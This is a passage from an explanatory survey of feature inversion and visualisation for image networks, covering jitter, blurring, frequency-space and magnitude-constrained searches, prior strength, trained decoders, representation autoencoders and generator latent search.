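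The grid pattern from AlexNet's first layer, for example, repeats every four pixels, so if the image shifts at random by zero to three pixels in each direction, every pixel lands equally often on the favoured and neglected positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi set the number of possible shifts in each direction to a quarter of the chosen layer's stride, measured in input pixels. That gives shifts of zero to three pixels for AlexNet's third to fifth convolutions, which have a stride of 16. For the first convolution, the rule allows only a shift of zero, so there is no jitter.

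A standard identity shows what jitter does to the objective. If Φ̄ is the average code over all the shifts, then

E_τ‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ₀‖² = ‖Φ̄ − Φ₀‖² + E_τ‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ̄‖²

The first term on the right measures how well the average code matches the target. The second measures how much the code changes as the image moves, so it acts as an implicit regulariser. It heavily penalises noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, because a shift of one pixel destroys their effect. Unlike total variation, this penalty depends on the encoder, so two encoders inverted with identical jitter settings do not have quite the same prior. This is a drawback when comparing them.

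Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter generally made images crisper. The improvement was greatest in activation maximisation, where images generated for AlexNet's "tree frog" unit showed larger and clearer structures. Judging from the formula, inversion probably benefits less because its target code belongs to a photograph in one exact position, whereas a tree frog unit should respond to a frog wherever it is. Even the original photograph doesn't match the target code perfectly once it has moved. This is why a final run without jitter slightly improves the match.

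Random rotation and scaling work the same way and have the same conflict. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses both for activation maximisation. In every round, it adds a 16-pixel border, shifts the image by up to eight pixels, scales and rotates it at random, and crops it to 224 × 224. A code that still contains an object's angle would conflict with the rotations, so for inversion they have to be small or the angle will be blurred.

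Plug-In Inversion, a method that Amin Ghiasi and colleagues published in 2022, also varies colour, multiplying each colour channel by a random factor and adding a random amount. They wanted to replace penalties such as total variation, which need separate tuning for each network, with a set of random changes that works for many architectures. The method generates images of a chosen class, so it doesn't have to recover the colours of any particular photograph. In feature inversion, strong colour shifts would conflict with any colour information in the code.

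### Blurring the image and blurring the gradient

In 2015, Jason Yosinski and colleagues tried a more direct approach. During the search, they blurred the image and set pixels to zero if they had small values or little effect on the activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe this as another regulariser for the same kind of search.

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. It multiplies the strength of a wave of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by exp(−2π²σ²f²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. With σ = 1, stripes that repeat every two pixels keep less than 1% of their strength after one blur, those that repeat every eight pixels keep 73%, and those that repeat every 64 pixels keep more than 99%. Fine detail can survive only if the code's derivatives rebuild it after every blur. Noise left over from the start disappears because nothing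 rebuilds it, but real fine detail also fades if the derivatives rebuild it too weakly.

Setting pixels to zero removes the faint clutter around an object. Zero is the average colour in most of these networks, so this also leaves flat patches. A flat patch can mean either that the code holds no information about that area or that the area's effect fell below a threshold.

Blurring the image has much the same effect as the total variation penalty with β = 2. One step of gradient descent on that penalty moves each pixel towards the average of its four neighbours, so the step is itself a slight blur. Both change which image is best. The search can no longer stop at a sharp image that matches the code perfectly, because the next blur would change it.

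Szokalski and Modrzejewski blur the gradient strongly at first and less later on, so that the search settles coarse shapes before details. Blurring changes the path the search takes, and therefore which stopping point it reaches. The possible stopping points stay the same, because a blurred gradient is zero only where the original gradient is zero.

### Searching in frequencies

The same distinction applies to changes of coordinates. A picture is a grid of pixel values, but it is also a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform converts one description into the other without losing anything. Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that poor visualisations often come from optimisation problems that standard techniques can solve. One such technique is to adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels:

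x = F⁻¹(s · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, z holds the adjustable numbers, and s scales each of them, typically by one over its frequency. An ordinary gradient step applies this scaling twice, once when the derivative passes back to z and again when the change in z passes forward to the image. If two waves have equal derivatives, one with 100 cycles across the picture therefore changes 1/10,000 as much as one with a single cycle.

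A two-pixel example shows how this affects the result. Suppose the encoder records only 2p + q, the target is 10, and the search starts from (0, 0). In pixel coordinates, every step changes p twice as much as q, and the search ends at (4, 2). If the same image is instead described by its average m and its fine detail h, with p = m + h/10 and q = m − h/10, the code becomes 3m + 0.1h. Nearly all the movement then goes into the average, and the search ends at about (p, q) = (3.34, 3.32).

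Both images match the code exactly, so an objective without a regulariser has the same value for both. The coordinates determined which one the search found. If a smoothness penalty had made one image the best, both searches would have reached it, given enough steps. A change of coordinates acts as a prior only when the code doesn't fully determine the image, when the objective has several local minima, or when the search stops early. All of these are common with deep networks.

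Starting noise also does less harm. Random values of z give a cloudy image with weak fine detail, so any noise that remains after the search looks soft instead of grainy. The disadvantage is that each wave covers the whole picture, so an adjustment that improves one corner slightly changes every other part, and the code may constrain those parts too weakly to undo the change.

The search can also use new coordinates for colour. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so randomly changing just one usually gives an unnatural tint. The blog post *Feature visualisation More!* describes the usual remedy, principal component analysis on the colours of ImageNet photographs, which finds three mixtures of red, green and blue that vary independently of one another on average. If the search adjusts these mixtures and takes the largest steps in the one that varies most,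 it changes brightness more readily than tint, but photographs with unusual colours become harder to reconstruct.

### Fixing the strengths of the waves

Thomas Fel and colleagues went further in 2023 with magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over a collection of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write the image as

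x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the adjustable phases.

Phases have a large effect on what a picture shows. Suppose three waves with frequencies of 1, 3 and 5 and strengths of 1, 1/3 and 1/5 are added together. If they all start from zero together, the sum rises steeply and then stays between about 0.69 and 0.93 for most of a half-cycle, which looks like an edge beside a roughly flat area. If their crests coincide instead, the sum has a sharp peak of 1.53, even though the magnitudes are the same. Fixing the magnitudes prevents the search from adding extra high-frequency power but still lets it build edges, which a total variation penalty with β = 2 would discourage. Under MACO, that penalty would be pointless because its value would be almost the same for every candidate image.

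MACO rules out most images as possible results, so it is more than a change of coordinates. It excludes almost every individual photograph, because a foggy field, for example, has much less fine detail than average and a gravel path has much more. This hardly matters for activation maximisation, but it means that inversion usually cannot produce the original image. An image has only about half as many independent phases as pixel values, or roughly 77,000 for AlexNet's input. AlexNet's first convolution outputs 290,400 numbers, so a close match is unlikely there, while a deep layer with a thousand outputs leaves far more room. The fixed magnitudes also force the image to contain an average amount of detail. If matching the code requires a plain background, the detail has to go elsewhere in the image, and if the code does not constrain the background, texture can fill it without any support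 from the code.

Picard and colleagues used MACO for a task they describe as similar to feature inversion. They were studying tests that evaluate explanation methods by replacing parts of a photograph with filler and recording how a network's output changes. Grey or black filler isn't neutral, since networks often make confident predictions from it. The researchers therefore looked for an image that would make all the activations in the next-to-last layer zero, in effect inverting a code of zeros. The results differed greatly between networks. The images balanced removing information and staying close to the training images better than ordinary fillers did, as judged by the network's own activations. The code of zeros didn't come from a photograph, so the experiment can't show how faithfully MACO would recover one.

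### How strong the prior should be

The weight on the prior relative to the code has to change with depth. The table gives the average errors from Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 experiment for some of AlexNet's layers, at three weights on the smoothness penalty.

| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
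| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Last layer | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

A strong smoothness penalty makes reconstructions from the first layer much less accurate, because that layer's code contains fine detail that a smooth image can't reproduce. The penalty conflicts much less with the last layer's code. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a weight of 0.5 for layers 1 to 6, 5 for layers 7 to 12, and 50 for layers 13 to 20.

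They based these choices partly on the errors and partly on how the images looked. Error alone would usually have favoured the weakest penalty, but they wanted images that made visual sense. At layer 13, the fifth convolution, the error at the chosen penalty weight was twice the error at the lowest weight.

In 2016, they set the balance with C instead, and a smaller C means a stronger prior. For AlexNet, C is 300 up to the third convolution, 100 for the fourth, 20 for the fifth, and 1 from the last pooling layer onwards. For VGG-VD-16, C stays at 300 up to the last convolution of the fourth block and reaches 1 only after the fifth block.

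This schedule makes it harder to compare layers. The smoothness prior gets stronger with depth, and a stronger prior blurs an image whatever its code contains. So although reconstructions from deeper layers look blurrier, the deeper codes may not contain less detail. Only comparisons at a fixed strength, or between neighbouring layers with the same setting, avoid this problem.

In one of several checks on their settings, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that, with a suitable C, AlexNet assigned more than 80% of the reconstructions to the same class as the original photograph in most cases. This suggests that the remaining mismatch was usually too small to change the classification. It isn't evidence that the images look natural, since noise with a code close enough to the photograph's would also be assigned to the same class.

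To measure naturalness, they compared histograms of the differences between neighbouring pixels in 100 photographs and their reconstructions. They used histogram intersection, which adds up the overlap between two histograms. If 70% of a photograph's differences are small, 20% medium and 10% large, and the figures for its reconstruction are 40%, 30% and 30%, the overlap is 40 + 20 + 10, or 70%. Weak regularisation gave the best overlap in shallow layers and stronger regularisation in intermediate ones, while the deepest layers showed little difference. Total variation acts directly on the differences that the histogram counts, so the result confirms that the penalty works as intended but doesn't independently test whether the images resemble photographs.

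### The study with 13 people

Mahendran and Vedaldi also asked people which images were easier to understand. They computed codes for 25 photographs at four AlexNet layers: the first pooling layer, the third convolution after its ReLU, the last pooling layer and the final layer. They inverted each code with no regularisation, weak regularisation (C = 100) and strong regularisation (C = 1). The 13 participants did not know this line of research, and some knew nothing about computer vision. Each trial showed two reconstructions of the same code at different strengths, and the participant picked the one "whose content is more easily understood". Each person's first five votes were practice and did not count.

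Participants preferred at least some regularisation for every layer, and strong regularisation had a clear advantage for the deepest ones. The comparison with no regularisation is convincing, since even a simple smoothness rule made the pictures easier to read. The study gives less support for the exact settings, because it tested only AlexNet and didn't include C = 20 or C = 300, both of which Mahendran and Vedaldi use for that network.

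Preference also doesn't measure accuracy. Participants didn't have to name the object, so they could prefer a clear picture of the wrong thing. Vondrick and colleagues' test of HOG reconstructions was stricter in this respect, because people had to say what they saw and could be wrong. The risk is fairly small with a smoothness penalty, which can blur a shape but can't add features specific to birds or cars. It becomes serious with learned priors, because they can add such features.

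Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* objects that researchers who make images to show what a network has learned adjust the objective and its settings until the pictures look right to them. They also don't register their procedure in advance. This objection applies to inversion too. If researchers choose the strength of the prior because it gives recognisable animals, the fact that they are recognisable is weak evidence about the network.

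### Current use

Most of these techniques were still in use in 2025 and 2026, though mainly for activation maximisation. Flovik uses them to study sparse autoencoders, as do Szokalski and Modrzejewski. These small networks re-express a layer's activations so that only a few numbers are active at once. Each number, called a feature, is then easier to interpret than a single activation of the original network.

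Flovik visualises features from an image classifier. Szokalski and Modrzejewski work with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and search over its compressed representation of an image instead of over pixels. They run the search on both a layer's original channels and autoencoder features.

| Technique | Flovik | Szokalski and Modrzejewski, original channels | Szokalski and Modrzejewski, autoencoder features |
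|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large values | Yes, exponent 2 | Yes, only beyond ±3 | Yes, only beyond ±3 |
| Total variation | Yes, β = 1 | Yes, β = 1 | No |
| Shifts, rotation, scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient blurring | No | Yes | No |
| Weakening high frequencies in the gradient | No | Yes | Yes |

Both papers use total variation with β = 1, which produced spikes in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions. Random shifts may reduce this problem because the image's sampling points are no longer fixed, but neither paper tests this.

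Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned their settings one group at a time by looking at images for 30 original channels and 30 autoencoder features. Weakening high frequencies in the gradient helped or made no difference in nearly every comparison. Mild total variation and gradient blurring improved the images for original channels, but autoencoder features were very sensitive to smoothing and looked better without it. The best smoothing setting can therefore depend on the kind of code, even within the same layer.

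MACO is also still in use. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used it to make images that strongly activate the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision, then checked whether the classifier gave each new image the same class as the original. The score was 0.92 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 0.11 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. The transformer's score rose to 0.99 when they chose the six units from a sparse autoencoder instead. Both transformer experiments used the same prior, so MACO probably didn't cause the low score.

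In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's experiments, the starting image mattered more than any of the penalties. Every search that didn't start from an image generated by Stable Diffusion collapsed into high-frequency noise. They tested this early in their tuning, so a better combination of penalties might have prevented some of these failures. But even with the final settings, some original channels gave only noise or mixed fragments of animals. One of these channels normally has activations between 3 and 5, and the search raised it to 14.3 with an image of fur, eyes and paws that belonged to no particular animal.

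## Networks trained to turn activations back into images

A smoothness penalty discourages noise, but it contains no information about what grass, faces or sky look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, obtained that kind of prior from photographs. They ran a fixed encoder on the ImageNet training set, which gave them over a million pairs of an image and its code, and trained a second network, the decoder, to predict the image from the code. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to minimise the total squared pixel error,

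Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(Φ(xᵢ))‖²

where xᵢ is a training photograph and f(Φ(xᵢ)) is the decoder's output for its code. The formula has no regulariser and no constant C to set. The prior comes entirely from the training photographs and the design of the decoder.

### Why the best output is an average

Suppose that, among all photographs with a certain code, a given pixel is 0 half the time and 200 the other half. The decoder receives the same code in both cases, so it has to give the same output. If it outputs 100, it is wrong by 100 every time, for a squared error of 10,000. If it outputs 0, the squared error is zero half the time and 40,000 the other half, or 20,000 on average. Outputting 200 gives the same average. The best output is therefore 100, a grey that the pixel never has in these photographs.

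The same holds in general. Let m be the pixel's average over all photographs with this code, weighted by their probability, and let a be the decoder's output. Writing x − a as (x − m) + (m − a) and squaring gives

(x − a)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − a) + (m − a)²

On average, x − m is zero, so the middle term disappears. The first term averages to the pixel's variance, which doesn't depend on the output. The last term is smallest when a = m. The total error is a sum over pixels, and a flexible enough decoder can give a different output for every code, so the best decoder outputs the average of every pixel:

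f(Φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀]

Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image, the average of all natural images that could have produced the code, weighted by their probability. If the pixel above had a 90% chance of being 200 and a 10% chance of being 0, the best output would be 180, with an average squared error of 3,600, compared with 4,000 for an output of 200.

Averaging turns uncertainty about position into blur. Suppose a row of five pixels changes from 0 to 200 at a sharp edge, and the code implies only that the edge is equally likely to come after the first, second, third or fourth pixel. The average row is 0, 50, 100, 150, 200, so the edge becomes a ramp as wide as the range of possible positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore interpret the amount of blur as the encoder's degree of invariance.

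However, blur can overstate how much information the code has lost. For example, a code might specify that an area has black and white stripes, but not which stripes are black. Half of the matching photographs are then negatives of the other half, and their average is plain grey. The output therefore has no stripes, even though the code fully determines the texture.

Some blur also comes from the decoder. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) added convolutional layers to their decoder for AlexNet's first fully connected layer. With the encoder unchanged, the pixel error fell from 51% to 46% of the average distance between two photographs. In the 2015 paper, they had also trained autoencoders, in which the encoder is trained along with the decoder. These had much lower errors for deep layers, so the decoder's design could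 produce sharper images from codes that kept more detail. This suggests that much of the blur in the deep layers' reconstructions came from AlexNet's codes.

### The decoder and its cost

The decoder for AlexNet's last layer takes 1,000 numbers as input. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn them into 4,096 numbers, which the decoder rearranges into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 numbers at each position. Five up-convolutions each double the grid's width and height, producing a 128 × 128 pixel colour image. An up-convolution puts each value in the top left corner of a 2 × 2 block, fills the other three places with zeros, and applies an ordinary convolution, which spreads the values into the gaps.

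Codes with a different layout need a different decoder. For HOG, Dosovitskiy and Brox used a decoder with two branches. One shrinks the description to a 4 × 4 grid to combine evidence from large areas, and the other keeps the full grid for fine detail. They found the first branch crucial for estimating overall brightness. SIFT's patches lie at irregular positions, so they divided the image into cells four pixels wide. In each cell they stored the descriptor found there, if any, along with its exact position, orientation and scale. The decoder produced a natural-looking, only slightly blurred image from the roughly 3,000 descriptors of one photograph.

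Each AlexNet layer needed its own decoder, and training took between 15 and 60 passes through the training set. Once trained, a decoder inverted a code in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search at the time. Like HOGgles, however, the decoder can't correct a mismatch between the reconstructed image's code and the target code.

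Training requires only pairs of images and codes, so the encoder doesn't have to be differentiable. Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated this on local binary patterns (LBP). LBP records which of a pixel's eight neighbours are brighter than it, then counts the resulting patterns in cells of 16 × 16 pixels. A very small change to a pixel usually reverses none of these comparisons, so the derivatives are zero almost everywhere and a gradient search has no direction to follow. They mention recordings of brain activity as another case that a gradient search could not handle directly.

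### Why the ranking depends on the error measure

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured reconstruction error in image space and divided it by the average distance between two test photographs. Their decoders had errors of 0.24 on HOG, 0.28 on SIFT and 0.38 on LBP. The table compares their HOG results with Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 results, which normalize distances between codes in a similar way.

| Method for HOG | Feature-space error | Image-space error |
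|---|---|---|
| HOGgles | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Direct search | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Trained decoder | not measured | 0.24 |

The direct search matched codes more closely than HOGgles did, but its pixel error was slightly higher. A decoder that ignores the code and always outputs the average photograph gives a baseline for the pixel scores. At a given pixel, the average squared difference between two unrelated photographs is twice the pixel's variance, while the average between a photograph and the average photograph is the variance. This decoder would therefore score roughly 1/√2, or 0.71, and both older methods did only a little better.

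HOG leaves out colour and absolute brightness, so the search can succeed in matching the code closely and still get the brightness wrong over large areas, which pixel error penalises heavily. The trained decoder estimates these missing properties from its prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge that their method's lead is to be expected because it explicitly minimises this error.

Whether a search or a decoder ranks higher can depend on whether error is measured in codes or in pixels, even when both invert the same code. Suppose a code records only the larger of two pixels, and the pixels are (0, 200) in half of the photographs with code 200 and (200, 0) in the other half. The decoder with the lowest average squared pixel error outputs (100, 100), whose code is 100, so its output isn't a pre-image. A search with a smoothness penalty could find (200, 200), which matches the code exactly. But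 whichever photograph was the original, the squared pixel error is 40,000 for the search and only 20,000 for the decoder.

### Colour that was never in the code

Dosovitskiy and Brox converted every photograph to greyscale before computing its HOG, SIFT or LBP description, but trained the decoders to output the colour originals. Although the descriptions contained no colour information, the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some areas grey, including people in one photograph, and occasionally gave an object the wrong colour.

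The expected pre-image explains these results. If nearly all training photographs with a certain texture show green grass, the average is green. If the same shape of jacket appears in red, blue and yellow, the colours average out to something close to grey. The network gives an unusually coloured object its usual colour. A clear, correct colour in the output can therefore come entirely from the prior, so a lack of blur doesn't prove that the code contained the detail.

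Decoders for different descriptors typically agreed on the colours, but this may be because they had all learned from the same photographs, not because the codes contained the colours. Weinzaepfel and colleagues' reconstructions also took their colours from a database of holiday pictures, but one could trace each patch to its source. A trained decoder stores its prior in millions of weights, so nobody can look up which photographs a colour came from.

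The HOG decoder reproduced dark and light regions well, even though HOG's normalisation should remove absolute brightness. A small constant in the normalisation might have preserved some brightness information, so Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input image by 10 or 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, which rules out that explanation. They suggest that the decoder infers brightness by combining many local changes from dark to light across the image, and also by using the kind of scene. The experiment doesn't separate the contribution of the local changes, which comes from the code, from that of the scene, which comes from the prior.

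### Sharper images and what they cost

In their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the squared pixel error with a sum of three losses:

λ_feat ‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(x̂) + λ_img ‖x̂ − x‖²

Here x̂ is the decoder's output, x is the original, and the three λs are weights. The feature loss, also called a perceptual loss, compares the two images' activations in a network C, the comparator. A comparator that is insensitive to small shifts gives a low loss to stripes that are slightly out of place and a high loss to a grey area. Pixel error does the opposite. For example, when a black and white striped pattern is shifted by one stripe width, its pixel distance from the original is twice that of a plain grey image.

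The middle term is an adversarial loss. D is a discriminator, a network that outputs the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training alternates between improving the discriminator on real and reconstructed images and updating the decoder to raise D(x̂). If reconstructions are blurrier than photographs, the discriminator can use the blur to separate them, and its gradients push the decoder towards sharper output, so it acts as a learned natural-image prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave the discriminator the code, and they paused its training whenever it became too strong relative to the decoder.

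When only the feature loss was removed, the images were sharp but did not show the objects in the originals, because any natural-looking image that roughly fitted the blurred average gave a low loss. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. Removing the pixel loss made less difference, but training became less stable and artefacts appeared at the borders.

The table gives the errors for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, both as percentages of the average distance between two test photographs.

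| Method | Image-space error | Feature-space error |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder, three losses, AlexNet comparator | 55% | 48% |
| Decoder, three losses, VideoNet comparator | 51% | 57% |

A decoder trained with the pixel loss alone produces a blurred image whose code is nearly as far from the target as an unrelated photograph's code. The search matches the code more closely, but its pixel error is higher than the roughly 71% error of a constant average image. Training with all three losses gives a compromise. Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed reconstructions back through the encoder and decoder repeatedly. Several rounds did not significantly change the images from the three-loss decoder, but those from the pixel-loss decoder quickly drifted away from the original.

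Part of the improvement in feature-space error comes from the choice of comparator, AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which directly feeds the layer being inverted. VideoNet is a fairer comparator because it has the same architecture as AlexNet but was trained differently, to give similar activations to frames of the same video. With VideoNet, the feature-space error still fell from 79% to 57%, so the connection between the two AlexNet layers doesn't explain the whole improvement.

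A comparator's own invariances also affect the reconstruction. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders on small images, using a comparator that had learned to ignore colour changes led to inexact colours. Using AlexNet as the comparator corrupted fine details such as flower petals and ship sails, which they suspect was due to its stride of four. In a feature inversion experiment, such errors could be mistaken for properties of the encoder.

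Making the images sharper increased the pixel error from 46% to 55%. Some increase is unavoidable, because in the two-value pixel example, choosing either 0 or 200 gives twice the expected squared error of choosing 100. The more serious problem is that sharper images are harder to interpret. Blur shows where the code doesn't determine the pixels, but a decoder trained with an adversarial loss fills those areas with crisp detail that looks no different from detail the code does determine. Comparing several reconstructions of one code would help, but this decoder produces only one. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that adding random noise to its input doesn't produce varied images, because the training set has only one image for each code and the loss doesn't reward variety.

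### Decoders for current encoders

Many current encoders are vision transformers, which compute a vector, or patch token, for each small square of the image. Researchers still train decoders for them with plain squared error. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) build the decoder from four transformer blocks followed by upsampling layers, and train it on 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection. They scale every token to the same length before decoding to suppress outliers, which also removes any image information contained in the original lengths. Using the same simple recipe for every encoder suits their main aim of comparing encoders.

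Other decoders come from research on image generation. Image generators often work on a compressed version of an image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual compressed version with the patch tokens of an existing encoder. A representation autoencoder combines this fixed encoder with a trained decoder. Training the decoder is feature inversion, even though the goal is to generate images. The paper tested three encoders: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; SigLIP2, which learns partly by matching images with text; and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

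DINOv2 takes each photograph, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and produces 256 patch tokens. In the standard-size model, each token has 768 numbers. The decoder receives these tokens without the CLS token, which summarises the whole image. It is also a transformer, and it turns each patch token into a square of 16 × 16 pixels, giving an image of 256 × 256. Together, the patch tokens contain 196,608 numbers, as many as the output image, but they don't necessarily preserve every pixel value.

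The loss follows the same plan as Dosovitskiy and Brox's in 2016:

L1 + LPIPS + 0.75 · λ · GAN

L1 is the absolute pixel error. The median minimises it, rather than the mean, so the best output for the pixel with a 90% chance of being 200 is 200 instead of 180. LPIPS is a perceptual loss that compares two images by their activations in a trained network, and GAN is the adversarial loss. The factor λ is the size of the gradient from the first two losses divided by the size of the gradient from the adversarial loss, which keeps the two in balance throughout training.

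Training lasts 16 epochs on ImageNet. The discriminator starts learning at epoch 6, and its loss affects the decoder only from epoch 8, when the decoder already produces roughly correct images. The discriminator uses a fixed DINO network that divides images into 8-pixel squares. Zheng and colleagues chose it over a version with 16-pixel squares because it stabilised training and kept the decoder from producing adversarial patches, patterns that raise the discriminator's score without looking real. A learned prior can thus be vulnerable to unnatural patterns, like the encoders in a direct search.

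*RAE-AR* (2026) uses the same combination of losses with DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also describes pairing a fixed encoder with a trainable decoder.

Zheng and colleagues judge reconstructions mainly by rFID, which compares the statistics of a classification network's activations on a set of reconstructions with those on a set of photographs. Their decoders scored 0.49 for DINOv2, 0.53 for SigLIP2 and 0.16 for MAE, compared with 0.62 for the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, where lower is better. But rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, so a decoder that returned every photograph perfectly but in the wrong order would still get the best possible score, zero.

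Pixel error can be large even when rFID is good. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report an rFID of 0.60 and a PSNR of 18.93 decibels for a standard representation autoencoder. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error, and this value corresponds to a typical error of about 29 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they added the outputs of 23 of the encoder's layers and decoded the sum, rFID fell to 0.18 and PSNR rose to 27.03, a typical error of about 11. Because the decoder received this sum instead of the last layer's output, the better images are evidence about what the layers retain together, not what the last layer retains alone.

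Decoders built for generation are also less suitable for measuring information when they are trained on noisy codes. An image generator produces slightly inaccurate codes, so Zheng and colleagues add random noise to the codes while training the decoder. The noise improved the generated images but raised the reconstruction rFID from 0.49 to 0.57 for DINOv2 and from 0.53 to 0.82 for SigLIP2, which they attribute to the loss of fine details. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports PSNR and two perceptual measures alongside rFID, but it compares decoders trained with such noise to new ones trained without it, so a difference between two such decoders may not come from their codes.

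The learned prior also affects colour. DINOv2's training randomly alters the colours of its images, which encourages the encoder to ignore colour, and researchers had considered it impractical to recover pixels from such encoders. Zheng and colleagues' decoder recovers colours accurately for photographs like those in ImageNet. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) applied this decoder to computer-drawn frames from a robotics task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The shapes stayed in place, but the agent and the block came out in the wrong colours.

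Calvo-González and Fleuret attribute this to the difference between the drawings and ImageNet's photographs. The code may hold little colour, so that the decoder fills in what is usual for photographs, as the HOG decoder did with grass. Alternatively, the code may hold the colours, but in combinations that never occurred during the decoder's training. Retraining the decoder on such drawings, with colours assigned to the shapes at random, would help distinguish these explanations, because a prior could not then predict the colours from the shapes.

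## Generative models as the prior

A decoder trained on squared error outputs one image for each code, an average of the images that match it. A generative model also learns from photographs, but it can produce many different sharp images. Most of the methods below use such a model in place of a hand-written penalty. The deep image prior uses a similar network without training it.

### Searching a generator's latent space

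A generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image. After training, its weights stay fixed, and if the training went well, most values of z give a realistic image. An inversion can therefore adjust z instead of the pixels, to minimise

‖Φ(G(z)) − Φ₀‖² + λ‖z‖²

Each round works as in the direct search, except that the generator first turns z into an image, and back-propagation continues from the pixels through the generator to z.

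The second term keeps z close to the values the generator was trained on. Many generators train on latent vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, for which the negative log-probability is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. This penalty is smallest at z = 0, which is not a typical vector. If z has 512 entries, nearly every vector drawn from this distribution has a length close to √512, or about 22.6. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the penalty and holds z at this typical length throughout the search.

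Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a latent search for activation maximisation. They looked for the latent vector z that maximises Φₕ(G(z)) − λ‖z‖, where G is the generator, Φₕ is the activation of the chosen unit and λ is 0.005. Inversion instead minimises the distance between codes. Their generators were decoders that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained with three losses to reconstruct images from the codes of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, so the latent vector was itself a code.

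These decoders were not trained on latent vectors from a known distribution, so Nguyen and colleagues needed another way to keep z realistic. They measured the standard deviation of each entry of z across a set of photographs, and clipped the entry to between zero and three times that value. This substantially improved the images.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared decoders for four CaffeNet layers. Searching the codes of convolutional layers produced repeated fragments of objects, while searching those of fully connected layers produced coherent objects. The first fully connected layer gave the best images. They suggest that each entry of a convolutional code controls only a small area, so nothing in the code determines whether the image should contain one robin or four. This should be less of a problem in inversion when the target code already fixes the layout.

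If the generator was trained to invert the layer under study, the target code is a natural starting point for z. The first image is then the generator's ordinary output, and the search could reduce the mismatch between that image's code and the target, which the generator can't do alone. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

### When the generator cannot produce the true image

Unlike a direct search, which can in principle return any image, a latent search can return only images the generator can produce. Suppose again that an encoder records the sum of the first two pixels and the sum of the last two. The true row is (0, 4, 8, 0), so its code is (4, 8). A generator with one latent number z produces only rows of the form (0, z, z, 0). Their codes have the form (z, z), so none equals (4, 8). Without a penalty, the search finds z = 6 and returns (0, 6, 6, 0), with a squared mismatch of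 8. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, it returns (0, 4, 4, 0).

Suppose another generator produces only rows of the form (a, 0, 0, b). The search finds (4, 0, 0, 8), which matches the code exactly, although this generator can't produce the true row either. So a mismatch that remains after a thorough search suggests that the generator can't produce the true image, but an exact match doesn't show that it can.

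Nguyen and colleagues found that their generator drew the faces of people and animals badly, so an inversion that used it could show a distorted face even if the code represented the face accurately. The images also got worse as the architecture of the network under study became less like CaffeNet's. They were worse for the 22-layer GoogLeNet and worse still for the 50-layer ResNet-50, though Nguyen and colleagues note that the cause may be that gradients pass less well through deeper networks. Changing the training images mattered less than changing the architecture, and the generator worked well for an AlexNet trained on 2.5 million photographs of places.

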